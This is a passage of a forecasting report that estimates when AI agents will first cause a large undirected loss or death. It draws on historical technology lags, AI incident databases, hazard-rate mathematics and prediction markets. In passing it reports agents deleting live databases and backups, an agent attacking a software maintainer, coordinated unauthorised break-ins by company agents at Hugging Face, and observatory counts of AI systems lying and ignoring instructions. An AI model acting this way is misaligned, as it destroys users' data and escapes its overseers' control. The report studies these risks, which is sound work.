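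Driver assistance is probably the closest match to AI agents. People trusted Autopilot more than they should have, and Tesla held most of the evidence and could add Autopilot to cars already on the road through a software update. NHTSA's inquiry covered 43,781 cars less than nine months after the release. If agents had followed the same path, the first death would have come within a year of Auto-GPT's release in spring 2023. The public record contains no such death, probably because a car on a motorway can kill someone within seconds of a mistake, whereas most agents have been editing code and documents.

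Ransomware is less like AI agents than Autopilot is as a technology, but it is a closer match for how the harm could happen. An agent could plausibly kill someone by mistake by deleting or locking a hospital system. A patient would then die waiting for a test result, and doctors would have to work out whether the delay contributed to the death. Ransomware took 34 years to cause a confirmed death of this kind, although for most of that time it hit hospitals far less than it has recently. Forecasters who start from Autopilot and those who start from ransomware will therefore differ by decades before they consider any evidence about agents.

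The table also has a selection problem, because it contains only technologies that did cause the harm. A technology used for 50 years without killing anyone should count as evidence for a long wait, but it wouldn't appear in a list of famous first deaths. Adding four such technologies would raise the median from 7 years to 14. We don't know how many should be added, because people rarely document the absence of accidents. The table may also be biased in the opposite direction. Obscure early victims, like the people killed on colliery railways, are often missing from the record, which makes some lags look longer than they were.

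### Measuring use instead of years

Calendar time is a poor measure of risk when use is growing quickly, and miles, flights or hours of operation are better. A thousand robots working for a year have about as many chances to hurt someone as one robot working for a thousand years.

Autopilot is the one case here with a published figure. Scientific American's *What the First Driverless Car Fatality Means for Self-Driving Tech* quotes Tesla's statement that the Florida death was the first in just over 130 million miles with Autopilot on, compared with one death every 94 million miles for all vehicles in the US. At that average rate, one would expect about 1.4 deaths over 130 million miles, so the first Autopilot death came roughly when ordinary driving would have produced one.

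That comparison can't support much. CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016) includes a comment that a single event is too little data for any meaningful statement. Gao's death shows how fragile it is. If Autopilot was on in his car, and Tesla's mileage includes China, there had been two deaths in 130 million miles, or one every 65 million. A system that looked safer than the average car would then look more dangerous. (The average also includes old cars and every kind of road, so it was a generous benchmark from the start.)

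Lesser harms are more informative because there are more of them. NHTSA compared crashes serious enough to set off an airbag and found that the rate per mile fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. The figure covers all miles driven, including those with the system off, so it doesn't isolate Autopilot's effect, but it is based on far more than one crash. Counts of deleted databases could provide similar evidence about AI agents before a first death or a first $10 million loss.

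Growth also weakens the connection between how dangerous a technology is and how long its first harm takes. Suppose that use doubles every $d$ years and that the harm happens, on average, once in $N$ uses. The total number of uses so far then grows roughly as $2^{t/d}$, so the waiting time is approximately

$$t \approx d \log_2 \frac{N}{N_0}$$

where $N_0$ is a constant that reflects the amount of use at the beginning. If use stayed constant, a technology ten times safer would take ten times as long to cause its first harm. If use doubles every year, it takes only $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, extra years. If use doubles every six months, it takes less than two.

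The best reason to expect agents to cause a first confirmed harm sooner than the table's median is that they can be deployed so quickly. A factory had to buy and install each robot, while anyone could download Auto-GPT for free, and one operator can start a thousand agents in an afternoon. OpenAI had about 1,200 agents running in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. But nobody publishes a total for agents comparable to Tesla's mileage. A useful total would count hours of operation or commands issued, and separate agents that can reach live systems from those confined to a test environment.

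The technology can also change during the wait. In September 2016, after both deaths, Tesla updated Autopilot to switch off for the rest of a drive if the driver kept ignoring warnings. Miles driven before the update were therefore a poor guide to the risk of miles driven after it. Agents change much more from year to year than Autopilot did, and their permissions change with them.

### What the table supports for AI agents

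Counting from Auto-GPT's release, the time agents took to cause small harms is unremarkable. Replit's agent deleted a live database after a little over two years, and the PocketOS deletion disrupted other companies after about three. Companies and outside investigators have often confirmed harms quickly, as they did in the Hugging Face case. Official confirmation has been slower. Five months after the Hugging Face intrusion, no court has made a finding, which is normal for the cases in the table.

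Agents have gone about 3.7 years without a publicly confirmed case of a larger harm, such as a death or a documented $10 million loss that nobody directed. The railway, Autopilot and the aeroplane had all killed someone by that point, so they can't help estimate the remaining wait. The other five technologies took between 5.8 and 34 years, with a median of 10. The same intervals would put the first such harm from agents between early 2029 and the late 2050s, with a median of 2033. An official finding would come about 14 months later, in 2034.

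These dates are much less reliable than they look. Using later start dates for the internet and Uber, which cut the original median to 2 years, shortens their lags to less than 3.7 years and so removes both from the remaining group. That leaves the car, the robot and ransomware, with a median of 18 years, and moves the forecast from 2033 to 2041. Because there are too few cases, shortening the lags for two earlier technologies makes the forecast for agents later.

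The gap between December 2026 and early 2029 exists only because none of the eight hand-picked technologies happened to have a lag of four or five years, so it isn't evidence that those two years are safe. The table reasonably supports a range from 2027 to the 2050s. The rapid spread of agents is a good reason to put more weight on the early part of that range, but not all of it, because the table leaves out technologies that never hurt anyone.

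A range of 30 years is too wide to help a forecaster choose between 5% and 40% for the 2027 question. Forecasters can still use it to check overconfidence, such as certainty that a serious harm will come within months or that it won't come for decades. The confirmation lag is more useful. Six of the eight official findings took at least five months and four took more than a year, and the model question allows only six months after the end of 2027. A harm late that year would probably need a company's admission or an outside investigator's report to count, because an official finding would be unlikely to arrive in time.

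## Turning incident records into a probability and a date

Incident records cover AI itself and are numerous enough to show year-to-year growth, so they might narrow the wide range of dates that earlier technologies suggest. Forecasting how often incidents will happen is established practice in other safety-critical fields, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), but incident analysis in AI safety is still at an early stage.

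### What the records count

The AI Incident Database logged 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly count had stayed under 100 until 2022. Human editors check each submission, so the records are fairly reliable, but they appear slowly and over-represent English-language news and well-known cases.

A total for 2026 is harder to give because many of the records added this year describe older events. The AI Incident Database numbers its records in order. *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly summary of new records (Atherton, 2026), lists 1361 as the last one added in January. By mid-November the numbering had reached 1828, so editors had added 467 records in nine and a half months. Of the first 122 records in Atherton's list for May to July, 47 have a date before 2026, and one goes back to 2020.

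The totals also depend on where the editors look. After reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through local news there and found a cluster of cases the database had missed. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects news automatically and is much larger. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. The monitor held about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December, but some of the hazards are only speeches. Its entries for 2 December include Elon Musk warning that AI could wipe out humanity and the Greek prime minister warning students about deepfakes. The monitor can also count one incident several times, because it adds articles to an entry for only four days and OECD acknowledges that later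 articles are likely to become separate events. The facts of the Hugging Face intrusion came out over four months, so that attack could easily produce several entries.

The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds, has more relevant data. It collects reports of AI systems escaping users' control, lying and ignoring instructions, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). The count rose from 158 in June 2026 to 306 in July, with 1,664 so far that year, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in August (*报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%*, 2026). At that growth rate, the monthly count would be about 2,800 times as high after a year. Part of the rise may come from people paying more attention after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in late July.

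Companies know of many more episodes than the public does. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of them. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, adds from the same report that most had caused no known real-world harm. To turn that total into a rate of losses, a forecaster would need to know what share of the episodes cost anyone money.

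Surveys offer a partial check on whether the growth is real. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The AI Incident Database's count grew by 55% over the same period. Some of that growth therefore seems to be real, possibly because of repeated incidents at the same organisations, but some may come from wider news coverage.

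*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that even a database that overcounts some incidents is probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. That is fair for AI harm in general, but most of the records have to be removed before the count can serve as a lower bound for losses caused by autonomous agents.

### A forecast of the counts

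A statistical forecast from January 2026 projects that the AI Incident Database's yearly count will be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. It uses Poisson regression, a standard method for counting rare events, which assumes that incidents happen independently and that the expected count grows by a constant factor each year. Recorded incidents began rising much faster around 2021, so the model allows a different growth rate from then on. In outline, the expected count in year $y$ is

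$$\mu_y = \exp\big(a + b\,y + c \max(0,\, y - 2021)\big)$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are numbers fitted to the data, with extra weight on recent years. A second model splits the total among types of risk. The forecasters then ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a range that should contain the true count nine times out of ten.

A 6- to 11-fold rise over five years means growth of 43% to 62% a year. From 362 incidents in 2025, that would give roughly 2,200 to 4,000 in 2030. Booth (2026) reports growth of 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, so the forecast mostly extends the recent trend.

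The forecasters tested the model on 2022 to 2024 by fitting it to earlier years and comparing its predictions with what happened. They also compared it with a simple rule that carries the recent average forward. The model didn't beat that rule every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. The 2024 result is weak support for the model, since almost any model that assumed growth would have beaten a flat average that year. The forecasters also used the errors from these tests to set the width of their ranges, so the tests aren't independent evidence that the width is right.

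They acknowledge other faults. They scaled up the latest, incomplete year using typical monthly patterns, but haven't measured how long incidents take to enter the database. One person compiled half of the reports. The model doesn't account for new laws and has growth continuing forever, although it should level off once nearly everyone uses AI. Clusters like the one from Kosovo also break the assumption that incidents are independent, which makes a Poisson model's ranges too narrow.

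### How many records are autonomous losses

The forecast covers every kind of AI harm, most of which doesn't involve agents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's records, attributes 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors. The repository also reports that generated video, voices and images account for around half of all incidents, and that the share caused by people rather than AI has risen every year since 2021.

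The number of incidents in the tracker involving a fully autonomous system fell every year after 2022, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. That trend is weak evidence about 2027, because few people gave agents access to live systems before 2025. Language models also assigned the labels, and the pilot study comparing them with expert judgement, described in *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, covered only 10 incidents. Even an accurate autonomy label might not help, because the AI Incident Database's own scale defines a system as fully autonomous if it runs without simultaneous human oversight, which would include a scam bot that a criminal leaves running overnight.

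For now, reading the records is better than relying on the labels. Atherton's roundups for February to July 2026 list 257 new records and put 18 of them in the categories for agents and related software. Several of the 18 are misuse. In one, a user of the social network X tricked a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok into sending $200,000 in digital tokens. At least nine seem to describe an agent doing something nobody had asked for. Atherton mentions a Claude Code agent that deleted the live systems and backups of DataTalks.Club, a Google coding tool that wiped a user's D: drive, and an agent that deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop.

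Nine records in six months is a rate of 18 a year. Only about three of the nine clearly harmed outsiders: the PocketOS deletion, the outage at Amazon's cloud business and the attack on the Matplotlib maintainer. That is a rate of about six such incidents a year, regardless of size, and none of the three has a documented loss anywhere near $10 million.

Incidents with large losses are probably a small fraction of all incidents. When reviewers rated the severity of 99 older incidents for the AI Incident Database, they called 6 severe and 46 negligible. Those incidents mostly involved AI other than autonomous agents, so the 6% is only a rough guide.

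Incidents involving agents are probably growing faster than AI incidents as a whole. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, has 80 entries for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The number in which AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself rose from 13 to 79. These attacks are misuse, so they don't count as autonomous harm, but their growth suggests that doubling every year is a reasonable assumption for harm that depends on capable agents.

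### From a rate to a probability

The hazard rate, $\lambda(t)$, is the expected number of qualifying events per year at time $t$. Adding it up over a period gives the expected number of events in that period:

$$\Lambda = \int_0^{\tau} \lambda(t)\,dt$$

To get the probability of at least one event, divide the period into $n$ short pieces, each with a chance of about $\Lambda/n$. The chance that nothing happens in any of them is $(1 - \Lambda/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-\Lambda}$ as the pieces get shorter. So

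$$P = 1 - e^{-\Lambda}$$

When $\Lambda$ is small, the probability is close to $\Lambda$. An expected count of 0.05 gives a probability of 4.9%. The gap widens as $\Lambda$ grows, because some of the expected events fall in years that already have one. An expected count of 1 gives 63%.

If investigators can establish the cause of only some events, the forecaster should reduce the rate rather than the final probability. For example, if $\Lambda$ is 2 and investigators solve half the cases, the expected number of solved cases is 1, so the chance of at least one is 63%. Halving the original 86% would give 43%, which is too low because it ignores the chance that investigators solve a later case after failing to solve the first.

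### When nothing has happened yet

There is no confirmed case of an undirected $10 million loss to outsiders, so a forecaster can't estimate the rate by dividing events by years. Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula, handles this by assuming that every possible probability was equally likely before the evidence came in. After $n$ trials without an event, the chance of one in the next trial is

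$$P = \frac{1}{n + 2}$$

The answer depends on the length of a trial. Agents have gone about 3.7 years since Auto-GPT without such a loss. Treating each year as a trial gives 1/5.7, or 18%, for 2027. As the trials get shorter, the rule approaches

$$P = \frac{\tau}{T + \tau}$$

where $T$ is the time without an event and $\tau$ is the time ahead. This gives 1/4.7, or 21%.

A bigger choice is whether to measure time or use. If the use of agents doubles every year, they will be used slightly more in 2027 than in the previous 3.7 years combined. Replacing years with use in the formula raises the probability from 21% to 52%. Nobody publishes the amount of use, so both figures are defensible. The 52% may be too low, because almost a third of all use so far would have come in the last six months, and losses from that period may not be known yet.

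Laplace's rule also doesn't account for what agents can do or what they have permission to access, so it is most useful as a check on other estimates. A forecaster who says 2% for 2027 needs a good reason to be so far below the rule's estimate.

### Moving between thresholds

Records of smaller losses can help if there is a stable relationship between small losses and large ones. For many kinds of loss, the number of events above a size $x$ falls roughly as a power of $x$. If this holds for agents, the rates at two thresholds are related by

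$$\lambda(x_2) = \lambda(x_1)\left(\frac{x_1}{x_2}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means large losses are more common relative to small ones. If the loss threshold is raised tenfold, a tenth as many events exceed it when $\alpha = 1$, and about a third as many when $\alpha = 0.5$.

Suppose that at the start of 2027, agents acting on their own are causing ten losses a year of at least $100,000 to outsiders. The $10 million threshold is 100 times higher, so an $\alpha$ of 0.7 gives 10 × 0.01^0.7, or about 0.4 losses a year of at least $10 million. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives 1 a year, and an $\alpha$ of 1 gives 0.1.

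The same formula extends a forecast to higher loss thresholds. The next table starts from a rate of 0.4 losses above $10 million a year, doubling annually, and gives the chance of at least one loss above each higher threshold in 2027, whether or not anyone proves it.

| Value of $\alpha$ | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 17% | 5.6% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 11% | 2.3% |
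| 1 | 44% | 5.6% | 0.6% |

Forecasts made this way can't give a larger loss a higher probability than a smaller one. But nobody can estimate $\alpha$ for agents yet, because almost no incident has a published dollar loss. The accounting agent's $50,000 bill is one of the few available figures, and one figure isn't enough to fit a curve. The same relationship also may not hold for both small and large losses. An agent needs very different permissions to delete a small company's database than to disable a payment network, so the number of deletions may be little help in predicting the number of disabled networks.

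### Working the 2027 question

For illustration, this calculation assumes that the rate of qualifying losses is 0.4 a year on 1 January 2027, that this rate doubles every year, and that investigators have a 50% chance of ever attributing a given loss to an agent on acceptable evidence.

A starting rate of 0.4 is probably high. It assumes about ten undirected losses above $100,000 a year, while the database's recent records suggest about six losses a year, of any size, that harm outsiders. The rate would be realistic if most losses never reach the database, which is plausible when companies can settle privately.

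With yearly doubling, the rate at time $t$ is $0.4 \times 2^t$, where $t$ is in years from the start of 2027. The expected number of losses during the year is

$$\Lambda = \int_0^1 0.4 \times 2^t\,dt = \frac{0.4\,(2 - 1)}{\ln 2} = 0.577$$

and the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-0.577}$, or 44%.

Keeping only the half that investigators can attribute gives $\Lambda = 0.289$ and a probability of 25%.

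Now suppose that the evidence must also appear by 31 December 2027 and always takes six months. Only losses in the first half of the year can count:

$$\Lambda = 0.5 \times \frac{0.4\,(2^{0.5} - 1)}{\ln 2} = 0.120$$

The probability falls by more than half, to 11%, because the rate is growing and so most of the year's losses come after June.

| What the forecaster is predicting | Expected events | Probability |
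|---|---|---|
| A qualifying loss happens in 2027 | 0.577 | 44% |
| The same, and investigators eventually attribute it | 0.289 | 25% |
| The same, with the evidence public by 31 December 2027 | 0.120 | 11% |

The model question accepts evidence until 30 June 2028, so these inputs give a forecast of 25%. Using the same facts, a forecaster who overlooked that date could forecast 11%, and one who overlooked the need for evidence could forecast 44%.

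Real lags vary, of course. In general, if $q$ is the share of losses that investigators ever attribute, $D$ is the evidence deadline, and $L(x)$ is the chance that evidence for an attributable loss appears within time $x$, then

$$\Lambda = q \int_0^1 \lambda(t)\,L(D - t)\,dt$$

If lags average six months but follow the exponential pattern used earlier for grace periods, the 25% falls to 21%, because some evidence arrives after June 2028. The 11% rises to 14%, because some evidence arrives early enough for losses in the second half of 2027 to count.

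The AI Incident Database charts the gap between each incident and its first report, which could help a forecaster choose $L$. But these lags would be too short, because a first report rarely proves who directed an agent or how much the victim lost. The investigation can also be very large. OpenAI's review of its agents' unauthorised access covers 50 petabytes of data, according to Linford (2026), *OpenAI's cleanup signals a shift to outside oversight*.

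### Which input matters most

This table changes one input at a time, starting from the 25% forecast.

| Input | Baseline | Lower forecast | Higher forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses a year at the start of 2027 | 0.4 | 0.1 gives 7% | 1 gives 51% |
| Growth in the rate | Doubles every year | None gives 18% | Doubling every six months gives 35% |
| Share that investigators attribute | 50% | 25% gives 13% | 75% gives 35% |
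| Time until the evidence appears | 6 months | 14 months gives 7% | 3 months leaves it at 25% |

The starting rate matters most. Halving it has the same effect as halving the share that investigators attribute, but forecasters know much less about the starting rate. Changing $\alpha$ between 1 and 0.5 alone produces the range from 0.1 to 1, before accounting for uncertainty about the number of smaller losses. The best first step toward a better forecast for 2027 is therefore to collect data on the financial losses from past incidents.

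The lag affects the forecast only when it exceeds six months, and then the effect is large. The median wait for an official finding in the historical cases was fourteen months, so the forecast would be roughly 7% if only official findings counted. Also accepting admissions by companies and reports by outside investigators raises the forecast by up to 18 percentage points.

The lack of any confirmed loss so far limits how high the starting rate can be. If the rate has doubled yearly since Auto-GPT's release and reaches 0.4 at the start of 2027, agents should have caused about 0.27 attributable losses by then. The chance of having seen none would be 77%, so the baseline fits the evidence well. A starting rate of 4 would lower that chance to 7% and is hard to defend, but the evidence doesn't distinguish a rate of 0.1 from one of 0.4.

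A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should calculate the probability for each possible rate and then average the results. Giving equal weight to rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 1 produces a forecast of 28%. Putting the average rate, 0.5, into the formula instead produces 30%. The gap is small here but grows when the possible rates are further apart.

### From the same model to a median date

The median is the date by which the expected number of events reaches $\ln 2$, or 0.693, because $1 - e^{-0.693}$ is 50%. With yearly doubling, this takes

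$$t = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{(\ln 2)^2}{q\,\lambda_0}\right)$$

years from the start of 2027, where $\lambda_0$ is the starting rate. For any qualifying loss, proven or not, $q$ is 1 and $t$ is 1.14 years, which puts the median in February 2028. If investigators attribute only half of the losses, the median date of the first attributable one is October 2028. The public would learn of it around April 2029 if the evidence took six months. The earliest and latest of these three medians are 14 months apart.

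The model also gives a 10% chance that the first attributable loss happens by June 2027 and a 90% chance that it happens by March 2030. This range is far narrower than the one from earlier technologies, but only because the model treats its inputs as known.

Growth in the rate affects the date more than the 2027 probability. Without growth, the median moves from October 2028 to June 2030. If the rate doubles every six months, the median is April 2028. Growth also makes the date less sensitive to the starting rate. A starting rate of 0.1 gives a median of May 2030 and a rate of 1 gives December 2027, so a tenfold difference in the starting rate changes the median by less than two and a half years.

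### Where the model breaks

The formula assumes that one event doesn't make another more or less likely. If losses come in groups, such as when several companies install the same faulty tool, the same expected number of losses falls into fewer episodes. With groups of three, the chance of a qualifying loss in 2027 drops from 44% to 17%. The chance of an attributed loss drops from 25% to 9% if investigators solve all or none of the cases in a group, and to 15% if they solve each case independently.

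Agents are especially prone to failing together because thousands of them can run on copies of one model. Copies given the same impossible task may look for the same way around it, and they can influence one another. Globaia's *The Risks*, which summarises the independent investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, reports that participation among agents already present when the attack began rose from about a fifth to over 90% within hours. Treating those agents as hundreds of independent risks would have made such a large attack seem almost impossible.

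Shared failures can also cause a great deal of damage without making the answer Yes. If an update made one model delete records at 1,000 unconnected companies, costing each company's customers a total of $50,000, the combined damage would be $50 million. The answer could still be No, because the model question doesn't add up unconnected failures at different organisations.

Precautions after a scare would lower the forecast. If a frightening incident led companies to restrict their agents and halved the rate from July 2027, the 25% forecast would fall to 18%. By late September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July, according to Parekh. A pause in training wouldn't halve the rate by itself, because the agents customers already use would keep all their permissions. A scare also makes journalists and companies look harder for incidents, so the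 number of reports can rise even as the number of losses falls.

Sudden gains in capability are harder to include because a smooth curve can't represent them. Suppose a new generation of models in July 2027 gets access to payment systems that earlier agents weren't reliable enough to use, and this triples the rate for the rest of the year. The forecast would rise from 25% to 47%. A forecaster who gives such a jump a one-in-five chance should forecast 29%. Forecasters can't estimate that chance from incident records alone, because the records cover only what earlier models did with the access they had.

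## What forecasters now expect for larger damage, and why they disagree

Other people's forecasts are a useful check on a calculation like the one for 2027, which depends heavily on a guessed starting rate. But nearly all the open forecasts concern harms much larger than $10 million, and each crowd answered a different question.

### The LEAP survey of mid-2026

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) 70%, and the public 35%.

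The panel's experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the overall probabilities of the event gives a rough estimate of how likely it is by each date.

| Group | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16% | 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 18% | 35% | 70% |

The results are approximate because the product of two medians may differ from the median of the forecasters' individual products. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of the event at 90%, 60% and 20%, and the chance that it happens by 2031, if it happens, at 10%, 25% and 60%. The medians are 60% and 25%, which multiply to 15%. But multiplying each forecaster's own two answers gives 9%, 15% and 12%, with a median of 12%. "By 2031" could also mean the start or the end of the year, which makes a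 difference of a few points.

The experts' answers imply a fairly steady rate of about 3 to 5% a year from now until 2050. The worked example for 2027 assumed that the rate of losses doubles every year. If a 3% rate in 2027 grew that fast, the event would be almost certain by the end of 2033. So either the experts expect safeguards or slower adoption to hold the rate down, or they disagree so much that the medians don't show the growth some of them expect.

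Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Several of these are misuse, so even a perfect forecast of this event would overstate the chance of autonomous harm.

### The open forecasts side by side

The newest forecast is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced it. According to the project page, each model does its own web research, and the forecasts update weekly.

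The Metaculus figures appeared in a list in November 2025, alongside an older question about AI cyberattacks, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). The Manifold prices come from four markets, including *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100*, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident that causes over*, and *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035*.

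| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | 62% | May–June 2026 | Panel of over 300 |
| LEAP, superforecasters | The same | End of 2050 | 70% | May–June 2026 | Panel of 60 |
| LEAP, public | The same | End of 2050 | 35% | May–June 2026 | Panel of about 1,400 |
| Metaculus | 100 deaths or $1 billion, from AI malfunction | End of 2031 | 80% | November 2025 | 141 |
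| Metaculus | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, from AI malfunction | End of 2031 | 40% | November 2025 | 41 |
| Manifold | $1 billion or 100 lives | End of 2027 | 45% | October 2025 | 71 |
| Manifold | The same | End of 2030 | 71% | October 2025 | 71 |
| Manifold | $100 million from loss of control | End of 2026 | 25% | May 2026 | 26 |
| Manifold | Serious damage to a major company | End of 2026 | 21% | April 2026 | 7 |
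| Manifold | AI blamed for 1,000 deaths | End of 2035 | 73% | February 2026 | 6 |
| AIRO | AI catastrophe killing 10% of humanity | End of 2050 | 6% | 10 September 2026 | 4 AI models |

Only AIRO's forecast dates from after the Hugging Face intrusion. The older ones need adjusting for the time that has passed. If nothing has met the criteria for the two markets about 2026, and the risk was the same every day, the 25% forecast would have fallen to about 3% by 5 December, and the 21% forecast to about 2%. Late disclosures could raise both slightly.

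The prices on $1 billion or 100 lives can be brought forward in the same way. In October 2025, traders gave 25% to an incident by the end of 2026 and 45% to one by the end of 2027. If 2026 ends without one, the chance for 2027 becomes

$$\frac{0.45 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \approx 27\%$$

and the chance by the end of 2030 falls from 71% to 61%. These figures assume that traders would have learned nothing from the past year except that no such incident happened. After the disclosures of July 2026, some of them would probably have raised their forecasts.

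### How much the wording explains

Different damage thresholds could account for most of the gap between Metaculus' 80% before 2032 and the 16% that LEAP's experts imply by 2031. A malfunction that does $5 billion of damage and kills nobody would count for Metaculus but not for LEAP. The two groups could agree completely if both expected at least a 60% chance of a malfunction that costs between $1 billion and $100 billion and kills fewer than 50 people, which is high but possible.

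Differences in wording can't explain the gap between the forecasts for Metaculus' larger threshold and LEAP's. Any malfunction that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion also meets LEAP's threshold, so its probability can't be higher than LEAP's for the same date. Yet Metaculus forecasters gave it 40%, while the answers from LEAP's experts imply about 16% by the end of 2031 if "by 2031" means the end of that year, or about 20% if it means the start. Metaculus also excludes misuse and human negligence, which should make its figure even lower. Either the two groups must disagree about the risk, or the 41 people on Metaculus were careless.

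Forecasts can be much higher when they include misuse and military use. LEAP's experts predict that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, will reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. In the rapid case, they give a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. If a forecasting question counted all the damage from misuse in a year, the total could therefore approach $100 billion without a single disaster or any agent acting on its own.

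Forecasters may also disagree about what counts as AI. *What could small scale disasters from AI look like* discusses an early draft of the Metaculus question, which covered events "precipitated by AI" and did not mention malfunction. One reply suggested MCAS as an example, the automatic control system on a Boeing airliner that people blame for more than 100 deaths. If software like that counts, the event has already happened at least once and another within a few years is quite likely, but there is no precedent if only systems built on large language models count.

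Manifold's 27% for 2027 is about 12 times the 2.3% that the earlier threshold calculation gave for a $1 billion loss, probably because the market's criteria are broader. The calculation covered only undirected agents and losses to outsiders, while the market also counts other kinds of AI and some disasters that a person ordered.

### Thin markets and ways of pooling opinions

Seven traders set the 21% price for serious damage to a major company, which generally means a loss of $1 billion. A loss that large should be much rarer than the $100 million loss in the loss-of-control market, yet the two prices were only four points apart. The major-company market can also resolve Yes for other reasons, such as bankruptcy, but these are rare too, so it is more likely that nobody with a better estimate had traded.

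Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI* had even fewer traders, with three in December 2025. They gave a 64% chance that the worst three days would bring fewer than 100 deaths and less than $100 million of damage, but the market's headline figure was an expected toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. Nearly all of that average comes from the 5% chance they gave to the highest range, which has no upper limit. Moving one percentage point into or out of that range would change the expected toll by tens of thousands of deaths.

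Having more traders doesn't guarantee sensible prices across several dates. In July 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of an incident costing $1 billion or 100 lives at 53% by the end of 2028, 55% by the end of 2029 and 71% by the end of 2030. Those prices implied that the first such incident was eight times as likely to happen in 2030 as in 2029. By October the prices were 54%, 62% and 71%, a much smoother rise, although the market had gained only one trader.

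The method of combining forecasts also affects the result. In 2024, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, published estimates for possible precursors of existential catastrophe. On the question about AI, six members gave 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. Their average is 17%, their median is 13%, and the geometric mean of their odds, which Samotsvety published, is 9.7%. One member reported wavering between 0.2% and 20%, so even a single person's forecast may not be very stable.

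### Differences about AI itself

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050. They put it at 1% in a slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and at 5% in a rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Two people who agree about how dangerous any given AI would be can therefore differ fivefold if they expect AI to improve at different speeds.

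AIRO's models show a smaller effect over a shorter period. The estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when AI capabilities in March 2027 were assumed to be at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast.

Forecasters who expect the same AI progress can still disagree about how society will respond. Some LEAP forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before one could kill 10% of humanity. Others thought rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. If the first group is right, a $1 billion loss would make a much larger one less likely, an effect that forecasters miss if they simply extrapolate from small losses to large ones.

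Forecasters also picture different accidents. A trader on the loss-of-control market found it "hard to imagine" a $100 million incident without an AI autonomous enough to install itself permanently on unsecured servers. Someone who thinks this way will expect that much damage only from a far more capable agent. But an agent doesn't have to escape to do expensive damage. The PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds with only a token, and the same mistake at a payment company might cost far more.

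Whether experts or superforecasters give the higher forecast depends on the question. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament on existential risk, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. But superforecasters were slightly higher than experts on LEAP's 2026 question about 50 deaths or $100 billion, which suggests that forecasters can doubt AI will cause extinction and still expect serious accidents.

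Some individual forecasts are far higher than those of either group. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) criticises the habit of making up a number for the chance that AI destroys humanity, and quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at only 5%. Hubinger may know things about unreleased models that most of the panel doesn't, but people who worry about AI are also more likely to become safety researchers.

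AIRO's 6% by 2050 is three times the experts' 2%, and the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to unusual ones. AIRO's figure deserves some weight, but a catastrophe with no precedent is so unusual that the models' record on elections and prices is little help in deciding how much.

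### Why the MIT survey's figures are so high

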